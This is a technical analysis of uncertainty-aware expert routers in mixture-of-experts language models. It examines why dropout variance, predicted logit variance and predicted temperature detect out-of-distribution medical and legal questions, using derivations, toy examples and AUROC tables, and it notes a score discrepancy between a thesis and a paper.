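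In the toy router from the first section, the token (2, 1) has a dropout variance of 0.053 × (4 × 2.25 + 1 × 3), or 0.63. The token (0.2, 0.1) is a tenth as long, so its variance is a hundredth as large, at 0.0063. Gate entropy, by contrast, is higher for the shorter token.

Layer normalisation gives the vectors nearly equal lengths, so differences in length can't explain much of the result in real models. If every coordinate also had the same weight in the formula, V(u) would be almost constant and the AUROC would be 0.5. The AUROC of 0.79 must come from how the length is distributed over the coordinates. After a medical or legal question, the final token's vector has more of its length in coordinates that the router weights heavily.

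Training with dropout could produce such a pattern. Wager and colleagues show that, in logistic regression, it is approximately the same as adding this penalty to the loss:

½ · p/(1−p) · Σ_n q_n(1−q_n) Σ_d x_nd² β_d²

Here x_n is a training example, q_n is the predicted probability for it, and β_d is the weight on coordinate d. The penalty is essentially the dropout variance on the training data, with more emphasis on uncertain predictions, so training pushes the variance down for familiar inputs. A large weight on a coordinate that is nearly always zero in the training data adds almost nothing to the penalty, so an unfamiliar input with a high value in that coordinate could have a large variance.

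Wager and colleagues tested how dropout affects rare features in a simulation with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones. On examples where some useful features were active, dropout training reached an accuracy of 0.73, against 0.66 for an ordinary penalty on large weights. This supports the claim that dropout allows large weights on rare features, but applying it to the router is conjecture. Li's router also has an ordinary weight penalty, which shrinks the weights on rare and common features alike, and its training starts from weights pre-trained without this kind of dropout.

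A simple test would be to apply the formula to the ordinary router's weights. If the AUROC stayed near 0.72 on Granite, the signal would not depend on training with dropout. Neither the thesis nor the paper reports this test.

### Variance from a posterior fitted to data

A Bayesian posterior over the weights should behave differently. If the weights of expert i have a posterior covariance matrix Σ_i, the variance of that expert's logit is

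Var(l_i) = uᵀ Σ_i u

Dropout variance has this form too, but its Σ_i is diagonal, with entries p/(1−p) · W_di² that depend on the size of the current weights. In a fitted posterior, the training data determine Σ_i, and the variance stays large in directions the data did not cover.

Suppose a router has two input coordinates and two experts, its weight matrix W is the identity, and all 50 training tokens equal (1, 1). To keep the posterior simple, treat each logit as the output of a linear regression with a noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of 1 for each weight. The posterior covariance of each expert's weights is then (XᵀX + I)⁻¹, where the rows of X are the training tokens. The posterior variance is 1/101 in the direction of (1, 1) but stays at the prior value of 1 in the direction of (1, −1), because no training token has a component in that direction.

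| Token | Dropout variance | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), same as in training | 0.105 | 0.040 |
| (1, −1), new direction | 0.105 | 4.0 |
| (2, 2), familiar direction but twice as long | 0.421 | 0.158 |

The posterior variance of the new token is about 100 times that of the familiar one. Their dropout variances are equal for any weights W, because the formula uses only the squares of the coordinates. Dropout variance can detect a coordinate of unusual size, but not an unusual combination of normal-sized coordinates. The long token has the highest dropout variance of the three, although it points in the same direction as the familiar token.

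Li's other two methods are meant to approximate the posterior more directly. The first, stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG), continues training at a high, constant learning rate and records the weights. It then fits a normal distribution to them and draws new weight matrices from it. SWAG uses a simplified covariance matrix because the full one would be far too large to store. The second method trains ten routers with different random seeds and compares their logits. A qualitative summary in the thesis rates both methods as "Medium" for detection, the same as dropout, but neither the thesis nor the paper reports detection scores for them.

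Router ensembles and SWAG may not share the exact posterior's useful property of giving higher variance to new tokens. The gradient of the loss with respect to an expert's router weights is always a multiple of the token's vector. In the example, plain gradient descent can therefore move the weights only along (1, 1). Routers that start from the same weights would all give the same logits for the new token, (1, −1), so its variance would be zero. Li's ten routers all start from the same weights. SWAG has the same problem because it records the path of a single training run. The effect would be weaker in a real router, since thousands of different tokens cover many more directions and the optimiser is more complicated, but detection scores for these methods could still be disappointing.

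*Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) cites a 2022 result by D'Angelo and Henning that even exact Bayesian inference can be poor at detecting OOD inputs with common neural network priors. In the two-dimensional example, the variance in the new direction comes entirely from the prior, which contains no information about which new directions matter.

Li and Wicker make a related criticism of all three methods. They argue that uncertainty about the weights reaches the logits only indirectly, which makes it hard to choose a sensible prior and may give the logits an undesirable pattern of uncertainty. They therefore train a network to predict the variance of the logits instead.

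### Why gate entropy hardly changes

The dropout router's gate entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, p̄. Its average AUROC is only 0.003 to 0.005 higher than the ordinary router's, depending on the model, but the variance of the same samples separates the questions much better.

The reason is probably that disagreement between the samples makes up only a small part of the entropy. The entropy of an average splits exactly into two terms:

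H(p̄) = (1/S) Σ_s H(p_s) + I

The first term is the average entropy of the individual samples. The second, I, is the mutual information, which measures how much the samples disagree:

I = (1/S) Σ_s Σ_i p_{s,i} log(p_{s,i} / p̄_i)

If one sample gives two experts probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9), the averaged probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) and their entropy, the total entropy, is 0.69. The average entropy of the samples is 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37. Two samples that both give (0.5, 0.5) have the same total entropy, but their mutual information is zero. Total entropy therefore cannot show whether the samples disagree or agree that both experts are equally suitable.

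With a dropout rate of 0.05, the samples usually disagree much less than that. The toy token (2, 1) has only two coordinates, so there are four ways to drop them and we can calculate the result exactly. The averaged probabilities have an entropy of 0.980, of which 0.925 is the average entropy of the individual samples and 0.055 is mutual information, which measures their disagreement. Disagreement is therefore less than 6% of the total, even though the logit variance is 0.63.

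The effect on detection depends on how much the average entropy varies from question to question. Suppose the average entropy has a standard deviation of 0.3 and mutual information is 0.03 higher on unfamiliar questions. The total then shifts by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which would raise an AUROC of 0.65 to about 0.68. The observed gains are even smaller. Li and Wicker did not report the two terms separately, so their sizes in the real models are unknown.

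Unlike mutual information, logit variance includes shifts shared by all the logits. If a row of W has the same value for every expert, dropping that coordinate moves all the logits up or down together. This adds to the logit variance, but the softmax cancels it, so the entropy and mutual information don't change. Logit variance could succeed because of disagreement between samples about which experts to use, or because of these shared shifts. Subtracting each sample's mean logit before computing the variance would show which.

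No published work appears to test mutual information at the router of a language model. The nearest evidence comes from models' predictions. *GEM-FI* (2026) applies the same split to an image classifier that combines the predictions of several output heads. Mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly than either the entropy or the largest probability, especially when the unfamiliar images were very different. But those heads predict an image's class, whereas a router's samples only choose experts. Pavlitska and colleagues also use mutual information for their model's predictions, not for its routing. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, define six signals from MoE layers, including router entropy, for detecting false statements, but they use a single pass through the model, which gives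 no samples to compare.

*OmicSync* (2026) uses something close to mutual information in a model for biological data. It applies dropout to the input of a gate that weights three types of measurement, draws ten samples and adds up the variances of the three weights. Because it takes the variance after the softmax, a shift shared by all the logits doesn't affect the result, just as it doesn't affect mutual information. The same calculation would work on the 35 samples that Li's dropout router already draws.

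## Logit variance predicted by a network

Dropout variance is computed from the token and the router's weights by a fixed formula, so it isn't trained directly as a measure of uncertainty. The predicted-variance router adds a small network that takes each token as input and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the router's logits for that token. Li designed two versions, one that treats the logits as independent and one with a full covariance matrix, which also describes how the logits vary together. In Li and Wicker's tests, both versions had a higher average AUROC than dropout variance on all three models.

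### How the router works

The ordinary router, with its weights frozen, computes the base logits, l_det = uW, from the token's vector u. The added network also takes u as input and has one hidden layer, a quarter the size of u (384 units in Granite). One output layer then computes a correction to the mean, Δμ, with one number per expert. Another computes the Cholesky factor L, a lower-triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal. The network outputs L because LLᵀ is always a valid covariance matrix. With 40 experts, L has 820 entries on or below its diagonal, and the version with independent logits keeps only the 40 on the diagonal.

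A sample of the logits is then

l = l_det + Δμ + Lε

where ε is a list of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose there are two experts with base logits (2, 1), a correction of (0.3, 0), and L with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the draw is ε = (1, −0.5), then Lε is (1, 0.2) and the sampled logits are (3.3, 1.2). The covariance matrix LLᵀ has rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), so each logit has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6.

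Training uses one sample per token. At inference, the router averages the probabilities from 35 samples before it picks experts, as the dropout router does. Picking experts separately for each sample and averaging the results could activate many more than K experts, so Li and Wicker average first and accept a slightly different selection.

The loss has two parts:

loss = task loss + β · KL

The task loss is the usual penalty for a wrong answer. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the predicted Gaussian with a reference Gaussian that is centred on the base logits and has a variance of 1 for every logit and no correlations:

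KL = ½ (tr(LLᵀ) + ||Δμ||² − N − log det(LLᵀ))

The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries, and det is the determinant. The base logits cancel because both distributions include them in their means. KL is zero when Δμ is zero and L is the identity matrix. In the two-expert example, the trace is 2, the squared correction is 0.09 and the determinant is 0.64, so KL is ½ (2 + 0.09 − 2 + 0.446), or 0.27. Li and Wicker chose β separately for each dataset, typically 0.01 or 0.1.

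The warning signal is the trace of the covariance matrix, which equals the sum of the squared entries of L:

tr(LLᵀ) = Σ_ij L_ij²

The trace tr(LLᵀ) is the quantity that the dropout router estimates by sampling. For a fixed token, l_det and Δμ do not vary, so samples differ only through Lε, and the expected value of the sampled variance from the previous section is exactly tr(LLᵀ). With 40 independent logits of variance 1, an estimate from 35 samples has a standard deviation of about 4% of the true value. The predicted-variance router can compute the trace exactly from L in one pass, without sampling.

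### Detection scores

These are the AUROC scores for separating OpenBookQA questions from the four other sets. The gate entropy comes from the router with full covariance.

| Model | Signal | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MedMCQA | MMLU-Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | Variance, full covariance | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 | 0.749 |
| Granite | Variance, independent logits | 0.617 | 0.672 | 0.835 | 0.824 | 0.737 |
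| Granite | Gate entropy | 0.615 | 0.652 | 0.692 | 0.677 | 0.659 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Variance, full covariance | 0.631 | 0.729 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.773 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Variance, independent logits | 0.626 | 0.699 | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.756 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Gate entropy | 0.634 | 0.681 | 0.721 | 0.712 | 0.687 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | Variance, full covariance | 0.589 | 0.690 | 0.828 | 0.823 | 0.733 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | Variance, independent logits | 0.608 | 0.655 | 0.821 | 0.807 | 0.723 |
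| DeepSeek-MoE | Gate entropy | 0.615 | 0.635 | 0.677 | 0.657 | 0.646 |

On the medical and legal questions, the full-covariance variance beats gate entropy by 0.14 to 0.17 and dropout variance by 0.04 to 0.06. Under the same normal approximation as before, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would still flag only about 39% of the law questions on Granite, compared with 31% for dropout variance.

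ARC-Easy is an exception to Li and Wicker's claim that the predicted variance "consistently outperforms" entropy. On this dataset, the variance has a slightly lower AUROC than entropy in all three models, with both versions of the router, though most of the differences are within sampling error. With full covariance, the AUPRC is also lower, by 0.024 to 0.027. The network therefore detects a large change of subject fairly well, but it is no better than gate entropy at telling one set of easy science questions from another.

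### What the training teaches

The loss determines what a high predicted variance means, at least for familiar tokens. Consider a single logit with mean m and variance v. Near m, a quadratic curve approximates the task loss:

task loss(l) ≈ task loss(m) + g(l − m) + (c/2)(l − m)²

Here g is the slope and c is the curvature, which measures how quickly the loss grows as the logit moves away from m in either direction, beyond the effect of the slope. Averaging over the noise removes the slope term, because the noise is as likely to raise the logit as to lower it. It turns the last term into cv/2. The parts of the total loss that depend on v are then

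cv/2 + (β/2)(v − log v)

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives c + β(1 − 1/v) = 0, so the best variance is

v = β/(β + c)

A curvature of zero gives a variance of 1, the same as in the reference Gaussian. The variance shrinks as the curvature grows:

| Curvature c | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
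| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The variance responds most to proportional changes in curvature when c is close to β. If β is far larger than c, every variance is close to 1 and the signal is nearly constant. Li warns of this failure, called posterior collapse, and says β must be tuned carefully to avoid it.

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, derived the same result for any number of dimensions. They studied the variational autoencoder, a model that compresses an input into a random code and reconstructs the input from it. Its loss has the same form as the router's, with the code in place of the logits. If C is the matrix of curvatures, the best covariance is

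Σ = (I + C/β)⁻¹

*Embrace the Gap* (2022) later generalised this result, recovering it, with β included, as a special case. Both derivations are for autoencoders, so applying them to the router is an inference based on their losses having the same form as the router's.

A familiar token thus gets a high variance when noise in its routing does little harm, which may be because several experts would process it equally well or because the answer is already certain. Neither reason involves a lack of training data. The formula also doesn't include the number of training examples, so for a given curvature the best variance is the same after 5,000 questions as after five million, whereas epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate.

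#### Difficult questions

The formula also helps with the concern that the detection scores might reflect difficulty. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and raising a router logit by 1 changes the model's log-odds for the correct one by a. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, the curvature of the usual loss is

c = a² p(1 − p)

With a = 1 and β = 0.1, the best variance is 0.91 for an answer with p = 0.99 (curvature 0.01) and 0.29 for an answer with p = 0.5 (curvature 0.25). Noise does more harm when p is near 0.5, so the network should learn to predict less variance for uncertain questions.

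Medical questions are hard for Granite, and Li found that its answers to them usually have higher entropy than its answers to OpenBookQA questions. If the network applied what it learned in training to medical questions, it would give them a lower variance and its AUROC would be below 0.5. The AUROC is 0.844, so this kind of difficulty alone can't explain the result. Either the answers to medical questions are less sensitive to routing, which would make *a* smaller, or the network behaves differently outside its training data.

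#### Limits of the approximation

Kumar and Poole point out that the quadratic approximation is accurate only if the noise is small or the loss is close to quadratic. In their tests on handwritten digits, it matched the true loss best for small β. A router adds another problem because its top-K step makes the loss jump.

In the toy router with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first two experts process the token. Raising the third logit from 0 to 0.5 doesn't change the output, because the layer drops that expert and rescales the other weights. Raising it to 1.1 replaces the second expert with the third. The loss therefore stays constant until the swap, then jumps.

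Training follows the gradient of the loss at each sample, so it misses these jumps. When the weights are rescaled, small changes in a dropped expert's logit don't affect the output, so only the KL term acts on that logit's variance, pulling it towards 1. The paper's formula omits the rescaling, so a dropped logit still has a small effect through the softmax. Granite drops 32 of its 40 experts for each token, so much of the trace may come from experts that had little chance of being selected. This follows from the formulas, but neither the thesis nor the paper reports the variances of individual experts.

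### What happens on unfamiliar inputs

The second stage of training uses only OpenBookQA questions, so the loss does not train the network to predict a high variance for medicine or law. Any rise in predicted variance on those subjects depends on how the network extrapolates.

Research on other variance networks gives reason to doubt the predicted variance. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, trained one network to predict the mean of a noisy curve and another to predict the variance around it. Within the range of the data, the predicted mean was almost perfect, but the predicted variance was too low. Outside that range, the predicted mean was poor, and the predicted variance did not rise. This variance network had an easier task than the router's because its predictions could be compared with observed errors during training,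 whereas the router has no correct logits for comparison.

Detlefsen and colleagues built the desired behaviour into the network. They placed a set of reference points among the training data and measured the distance δ from each new input to the nearest one. The variance then became

σ̂² = (1 − ν(δ)) σ² + ν(δ) η

where ν rises from about 0 to 1 with distance and η is a high variance chosen in advance. On their test curve, only this method, together with their changes to training, avoided underestimating the variance, followed its changes within the data and raised it outside. A router could use the same formula with token vectors as reference points. Far from the data, however, the warning would depend almost entirely on the distance, and the predicted variance would contribute little.

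*Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) argues that such a design imposes the extrapolation arbitrarily, and proposes training on artificial inputs from outside the data instead. On the same curve, this produced variances that rose outside the training range, while the standard variational method without such inputs failed. Both papers find that ordinary training does not reliably make a network raise its variance on unfamiliar inputs, but they disagree about the remedy.

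The problem can also arise between groups of training examples. *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (2024) examines Bayesian networks and ensembles, which express uncertainty through disagreement between several versions of a network. These networks mostly follow straight lines between clusters of data, so their disagreement hardly rises in the gaps. The paper concludes that neither kind of network reliably measures epistemic uncertainty, a practical concern for patients whose features are each realistic but occur in a new combination. This evidence applies only indirectly to the router, because the router uses a single network to predict its variance.

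#### Why the variance may rise anyway

The observed scores show that the router's predicted variance usually rises on medical and legal questions. This may be partly because, in Li and Wicker's published code, none of the layers in the added network has a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. The diagonal entries of L are exponentials of the network's outputs, h_i, and the other entries are the outputs themselves. If a token activates none of the hidden units, all the outputs are zero, so L is the identity matrix and each logit has a variance of 1.

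This default is higher than the variance the network learns for most familiar tokens, if their curvature is positive. In the version with independent logits, a familiar token with h_i = −1 has a variance of e⁻², or 0.14. If an unfamiliar token has less of what the network learned to recognise, and so activates the same units half as strongly while no other units contribute, h_i rises to −0.5 and the variance to 0.37.

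The same design can also have the opposite effect, giving an unusual mixture of two familiar kinds of token a lower variance than either kind. Suppose two familiar tokens have vectors of equal length at right angles, and h_i = −1 for both. If the network's output is linear between them, h_i is also −1 at the midpoint. But the midpoint vector is shorter, and layer normalisation would stretch it by a factor of about 1.41. In a network with no biases, the output scales by the same factor, to −1.41, and the variance falls to 0.06.

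Both cases are conjectures about the trained network, but one could test them simply by adding biases to see whether detection gets worse, or by comparing the average trace on each set of questions with N, the trace when L is the identity. An untrained network would be a useful control. Its trace is close to 40 for every token on Granite, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even tiny random differences could separate two subjects. Neither the thesis nor the paper reports these tests.

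#### A related detector that works

Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, provide partial evidence in favour of this kind of training. They trained an image classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Its network predicts a three-dimensional Gaussian for each image, and the loss combines classification with β times a KL divergence. As a warning signal, they used the KL divergence itself, which they call the rate. These are its AUROC scores, along with those for the output entropy of an ordinary network:

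| Signal | Random noise | Handwritten digits | Clothes flipped left to right | Clothes flipped upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.687 | 0.897 |
| Output entropy | 0.873 | 0.732 | 0.660 | 0.856 |
| Output entropy, temperature of 100 | 0.992 | 0.889 | 0.678 | 0.921 |

The rate beat ordinary output entropy on all four sets. Dividing the ordinary network's output logits by 100 before computing the entropy worked better than the rate on noise and upside-down clothes.

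However, the rate contains information that the router's trace lacks. Alemi and colleagues compare each predicted Gaussian with a single distribution fitted to the codes of all the training images. An image gets a high rate if its code lies far from the usual codes, even when its predicted variance is ordinary. Li and Wicker's reference distribution moves with each token's base logits, so their KL term cannot show whether those logits are unusual.

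The router's KL term would also differ from the trace. In one dimension with no correction to the mean, the KL is 0.70 at a variance of 0.1 and zero at a variance of 1. If the predicted variance for unfamiliar tokens drifts back towards 1, their KL falls while their trace rises. A closer equivalent of the rate would compare each token's predicted Gaussian with the distribution of logits over the whole fine-tuning set, which Li and Wicker did not try.

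### Does the trace capture correlations?

Li and Wicker attribute the success of the full-covariance router to correlations between experts. They say the trace captures the "total volume" of routing uncertainty, including the correlations between similar experts. But the trace does not depend on the correlations. For example, two logits that each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of r have the covariance matrix [[1, r], [r, 1]], whose trace is 2 for every r.

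The squared entries in each row of L add up to the variance of one logit, so Σ L_ij² does not depend on the correlation between logits if their variances are fixed. In the two-expert case, L has rows (1, 0) and (r, √(1 − r²)), and the squares in the second row, r² and 1 − r², add up to 1 for any r. The claim may look plausible because the formula includes the off-diagonal entries of L, which are zero when the logits are independent.

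The determinant measures volume and depends on the correlation. In this example it is 1 − r², which is 1 for independent logits and 0.19 for a correlation of 0.9. The training code already computes its logarithm for the KL term, so testing it as a signal would take almost no extra computation, but neither document reports its detection scores.

Most of the improvement over gate entropy doesn't require correlations between logits. With independent logits, the variance scores an average of 0.737 on Granite, 0.756 on Qwen1.5-MoE and 0.723 on DeepSeek-MoE. These scores are 0.076 to 0.083 higher than those of the same router's gate entropy, which is about nine tenths of the 0.086 to 0.090 gain with full covariance.

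#### Variance that does not affect routing

Like dropout variance, the trace also counts shifts that all the logits share, which the softmax cancels. Without this shared part, the total variance is

tr(Σ) − (1/N) Σ_ij Σ_ij

where the last sum runs over all the entries of the covariance matrix Σ. In the two-expert example, this equals 1 − r. It is 1 for independent logits, 0.1 for a correlation of 0.9 and 1.9 for a correlation of −0.9. Logits that rise and fall together leave little doubt about which expert is better. A measure of routing uncertainty should therefore go down when similar experts have positively correlated logits, and this corrected variance does.

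On familiar tokens, the shared part may degrade the full-covariance signal only slightly. The task loss has zero curvature when all the logits move together, so the best variance in that direction is 1. This adds a constant 1 to the trace, which is about 40 on Granite when training begins. Training does not control the shared variance on unfamiliar tokens, so it could be larger or smaller there.

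As with the dropout router, gate entropy detects the shift hardly better than it does in the ordinary router, which suggests that much of the measured variance has little effect on routing. The extra variance on medical and legal questions may be small, or it may mainly move all the logits together and change the logits of experts with low probabilities. The probabilities may also already be nearly even, so that extra variance changes them little. AUROC can't distinguish these explanations because it depends only on how the scores rank the questions.

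#### What the full covariance may still add

Training with the full covariance could improve detection even though the trace ignores correlations. It raises the average AUROC by 0.010 to 0.017 over independent logits. Most of that gain comes from ARC-Challenge, where the increase is 0.030 to 0.037 in all three models. On ARC-Easy, the full covariance scores lower than independent logits for Granite and DeepSeek-MoE. The agreement on ARC-Challenge suggests a real effect, but it is weaker evidence than three independent tests because all three models answered the same questions.

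Full covariance lets the network put noise where it does the least harm. Suppose that only the difference between two logits affects the loss, with a curvature matrix of [[0.45, −0.45], [−0.45, 0.45]] and β = 0.1. These are the best choices for each version:

| Version | Variance of each logit | Correlation | Trace | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent logits | 0.18 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
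| Full covariance | 0.55 | 0.82 | 1.10 | 0.20 |

With independent logits, the network can reduce harmful noise only by lowering both variances, but with full covariance it can make the two logits move together and keep their difference stable. The full-covariance router then has three times the trace but less uncertainty about which expert to use. Its trace is therefore a different signal from the independent router's, even for the same token, but the example gives no reason to expect it to detect unfamiliar inputs better.

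In Kumar and Poole's autoencoders, the form of the covariance also affects the rest of the model, because the network that reads the random code is trained at the same time. Li and Wicker freeze everything except the added networks, so the covariance affects much less of the model, though it can still influence the correction Δμ and the hidden layer that both outputs share. On Granite, the output layer for L has 314,880 weights with full covariance and 15,360 with independent logits. The extra capacity alone could explain the small gain in detection.

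There is better evidence that full covariance improves the model's calibration, which depends on the sampled logits and therefore on their correlations. Li and Wicker fine-tuned and tested each of the three models on four question sets, and the full-covariance router had a lower expected calibration error than the independent version in all twelve cases. The gap was sometimes small, as for Granite on OpenBookQA (0.015 against 0.026), and sometimes large, as for DeepSeek-MoE on SciQ's science questions (0.016 against 0.095). These tests used familiar subjects, so they support modelling correlations to improve confidence estimates, but not the claim that correlations explain why the trace detects unfamiliar questions.

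## Predicted temperature, and the entropy it rescales

The temperature router adds a network that predicts a positive temperature T(u) for each token. The router divides its logits by T(u) and samples experts from the resulting probabilities. Li hoped that unfamiliar tokens would get a high temperature, which could then serve as a warning. The temperature was a poor detector, with an average AUROC between 0.509 and 0.559 on the three models. But the gate entropy computed after dividing the logits by T(u) reached 0.729 to 0.773, about as high as the predicted variance.

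### How the router works

The dropout and predicted-variance routers average the probabilities from 35 samples before they pick experts. Li and Wicker wanted a router that needs only one random draw. They kept the ordinary router's logits and used a network to set only how random the choice is, because modelling the choice directly would mean assigning a probability to each of the about 77 million possible sets of 8 experts from Granite's 40.

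The temperature router processes a token in four steps:

1. The ordinary router, with its weights frozen, computes the logits l = uW.
2. A network with one hidden layer (384 units in Granite) takes u as input and outputs a single number, a. The softplus function, log(1 + exp(a)), makes it positive, and the result is T(u).
3. The router divides every logit by T(u) and applies the softmax, which gives p = softmax(l / T(u)).
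4. It draws K different experts at random, one after another, with probabilities p.

The table shows the effect on the first toy token, whose logits are 2, 1, 0 and −1, when the router draws two experts.

| T | Probabilities | Entropy | Chance of drawing experts 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.865, 0.117, 0.016, 0.002 | 0.46 | 86% |
| 1 | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 | 0.95 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.455, 0.276, 0.167, 0.102 | 1.25 | 40% |

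As T approaches zero, the draw becomes the ordinary top-K choice. As T grows, every set of experts becomes equally likely.

A network trained only to answer questions correctly could make T very small for every token and so remove the randomness. To prevent this, Li added a penalty on low temperatures:

loss = task loss − β log T(u)

The penalty is averaged over the tokens in a batch, and β was typically 0.05 or 0.1 in the paper's experiments.

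Li and Wicker justify the penalty by comparing the router's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the N experts, which represents having no evidence for any of them. The KL divergence between the two is

KL = Σ p_i log(p_i / (1/N)) = log N − H(p)

Minimizing the KL divergence is therefore the same as maximizing the gate entropy. Because the entropy's gradients can be unstable, they used −log T as a substitute.

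The substitute pushes in the right direction but by a different amount. For a fixed set of logits, the entropy rises with temperature at the rate

dH/dT = Var_p(l) / T³

where Var_p(l) is the variance of the logits across experts, weighted by the probabilities p. (This is a different quantity from the logit variance used as a signal, which measures uncertainty about the logits.) At T = 1, the rate is 0.62 for the first toy token and 0.012 for the second, whose logits are 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1. A small rise in temperature adds about fifty times more entropy to the first token than to the second, but −log T rewards both equally. It also keeps rewarding higher temperatures after the probabilities are almost uniform, when hardly any entropy is left to gain.

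#### What a high temperature should mean

Suppose that raising the temperature by 1 increases the task loss by c. The part of the loss that depends on T is then cT − β log T. Setting its derivative, c − β/T, to zero gives the best temperature:

T = β/c

With β = 0.1, the best temperature is 10 if c = 0.01, 1 if c = 0.1, and 0.1 if c = 1. A high temperature on familiar tokens should therefore mean that flatter routing does little harm to the answer, much as a high predicted variance means that noise does little harm.

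Li's thesis argues that the temperature can serve as a signal because the network learns during training to raise it where more randomness is needed, which "often corresponds to ambiguous or novel inputs". But as with the predicted variance, the network would have to extrapolate to produce a high temperature on medical or legal questions.

### Detection scores

Li and Wicker report these AUROC scores for the temperature router. The entropy is that of softmax(l / T(u)).

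| Model | Signal | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MedMCQA | MMLU-Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | Temperature | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.512 | 0.523 | 0.509 |
| Granite | Entropy after division by T | 0.621 | 0.693 | 0.834 | 0.824 | 0.743 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Temperature | 0.537 | 0.515 | 0.530 | 0.550 | 0.533 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Entropy after division by T | 0.642 | 0.726 | 0.869 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
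| DeepSeek-MoE | Temperature | 0.521 | 0.508 | 0.613 | 0.595 | 0.559 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | Entropy after division by T | 0.606 | 0.677 | 0.819 | 0.814 | 0.729 |

With 500 questions on each side, guessing gives an AUROC within about 0.04 of 0.5 in 95% of tests. All four temperature scores on Granite are inside that range. On DeepSeek-MoE, the scores for medicine and law are well outside it, so the temperature rises somewhat on those subjects. It is still a weaker signal than the ordinary router's gate entropy.

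The rescaled entropy detects distant subjects much better than the ordinary router's entropy does. On MedMCQA, the gain is 0.15 to 0.17 in every model. It is 0.06 to 0.08 on ARC-Challenge and only 0.009 on ARC-Easy. Under the same normal approximation as before, a threshold on the rescaled entropy with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 37% of the law questions on Granite, compared with 17% for the ordinary router's entropy.

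### Two scores for the same router

The thesis and the paper give different detection scores for this entropy on Granite, although their other scores for that model match. The difference is large enough to reverse the conclusion about the temperature router.

| Signal on Granite (AUROC) | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MedMCQA | MMLU-Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature router's entropy, thesis | 0.607 | 0.623 | 0.683 | 0.672 |
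| Temperature router's entropy, paper | 0.621 | 0.693 | 0.834 | 0.824 |
| Ordinary router's entropy, both | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 |

In the thesis, Li concludes that the temperature router gives a less reliable signal than the other methods and rates its detection as "Low". In the paper, Li and Wicker describe the same router's entropy as state of the art.

The raw temperature has the same AUROC and AUPRC in both documents, to three decimals, on all four question sets. Two separately trained networks would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the temperatures probably come from the same training run, and the two documents probably compute the entropy differently.

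The paper states that it computes the entropy from the probabilities after dividing the logits by T(u). The thesis gives formulas for the logit variances and the temperature signal, but not for the entropy. It describes the entropy as that of the "expert selection probabilities", which could mean the probabilities before or after the division.

The thesis scores look more like those of an entropy computed before the logits are divided by the temperature. The temperature router's AUROC is within about 0.01 of the ordinary router's on every question set. Even with the same frozen logit weights, a small difference is expected because random choices in earlier layers change the token vectors that reach later ones. The AUPRC scores fit less well. On law questions, AUPRC is 0.612 for the temperature router and 0.686 for the ordinary one, a large gap for such a small change. Running the published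 code with both versions of the entropy would show which one produced the thesis scores.

If this reading is right, comparing the two documents shows that dividing the logits by T raises the AUROC on MedMCQA from 0.683 to 0.834 with the same model and questions. The improvement would then be due to the division, but the comparison would not show whether it matters that T differs from token to token.

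### Why the temperature itself fails

Li attributes the failure to posterior collapse, in which the task loss outweighs the penalty, so the network predicts a low temperature for every input and T carries no information. Li calls this "temperature collapse" and says it occurs without careful initialisation.

This is nearly the opposite of posterior collapse in the predicted-variance router, where too large a β pulls every variance to its reference value. The temperature router's reference distribution is uniform, which corresponds to a very high temperature, so a collapse towards low temperatures would suggest that β is too small. A larger β would raise the temperatures but might make them all high and equally uninformative.

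An AUROC near 0.5 shows only that familiar and unfamiliar questions rank similarly by temperature, not that the temperatures are low. They could all be 0.1 or all be 10, or vary widely for reasons unrelated to the subject. Averaging over ten layers could also hide a signal if the temperature rose in some layers and fell in others. Neither document reports the temperatures, so the evidence for collapse is indirect.

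#### Indirect evidence for low temperatures

The stability tests suggest that the temperatures may be low. Li and Wicker added a little noise to the token vectors and measured how much the set of selected experts changed, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. If one of Granite's eight selected experts changes, the similarity is 7/9, or 0.78. With the smallest amount of noise, the temperature router had an average similarity of 0.962 on Granite, as it would if one token in six changed a single expert.

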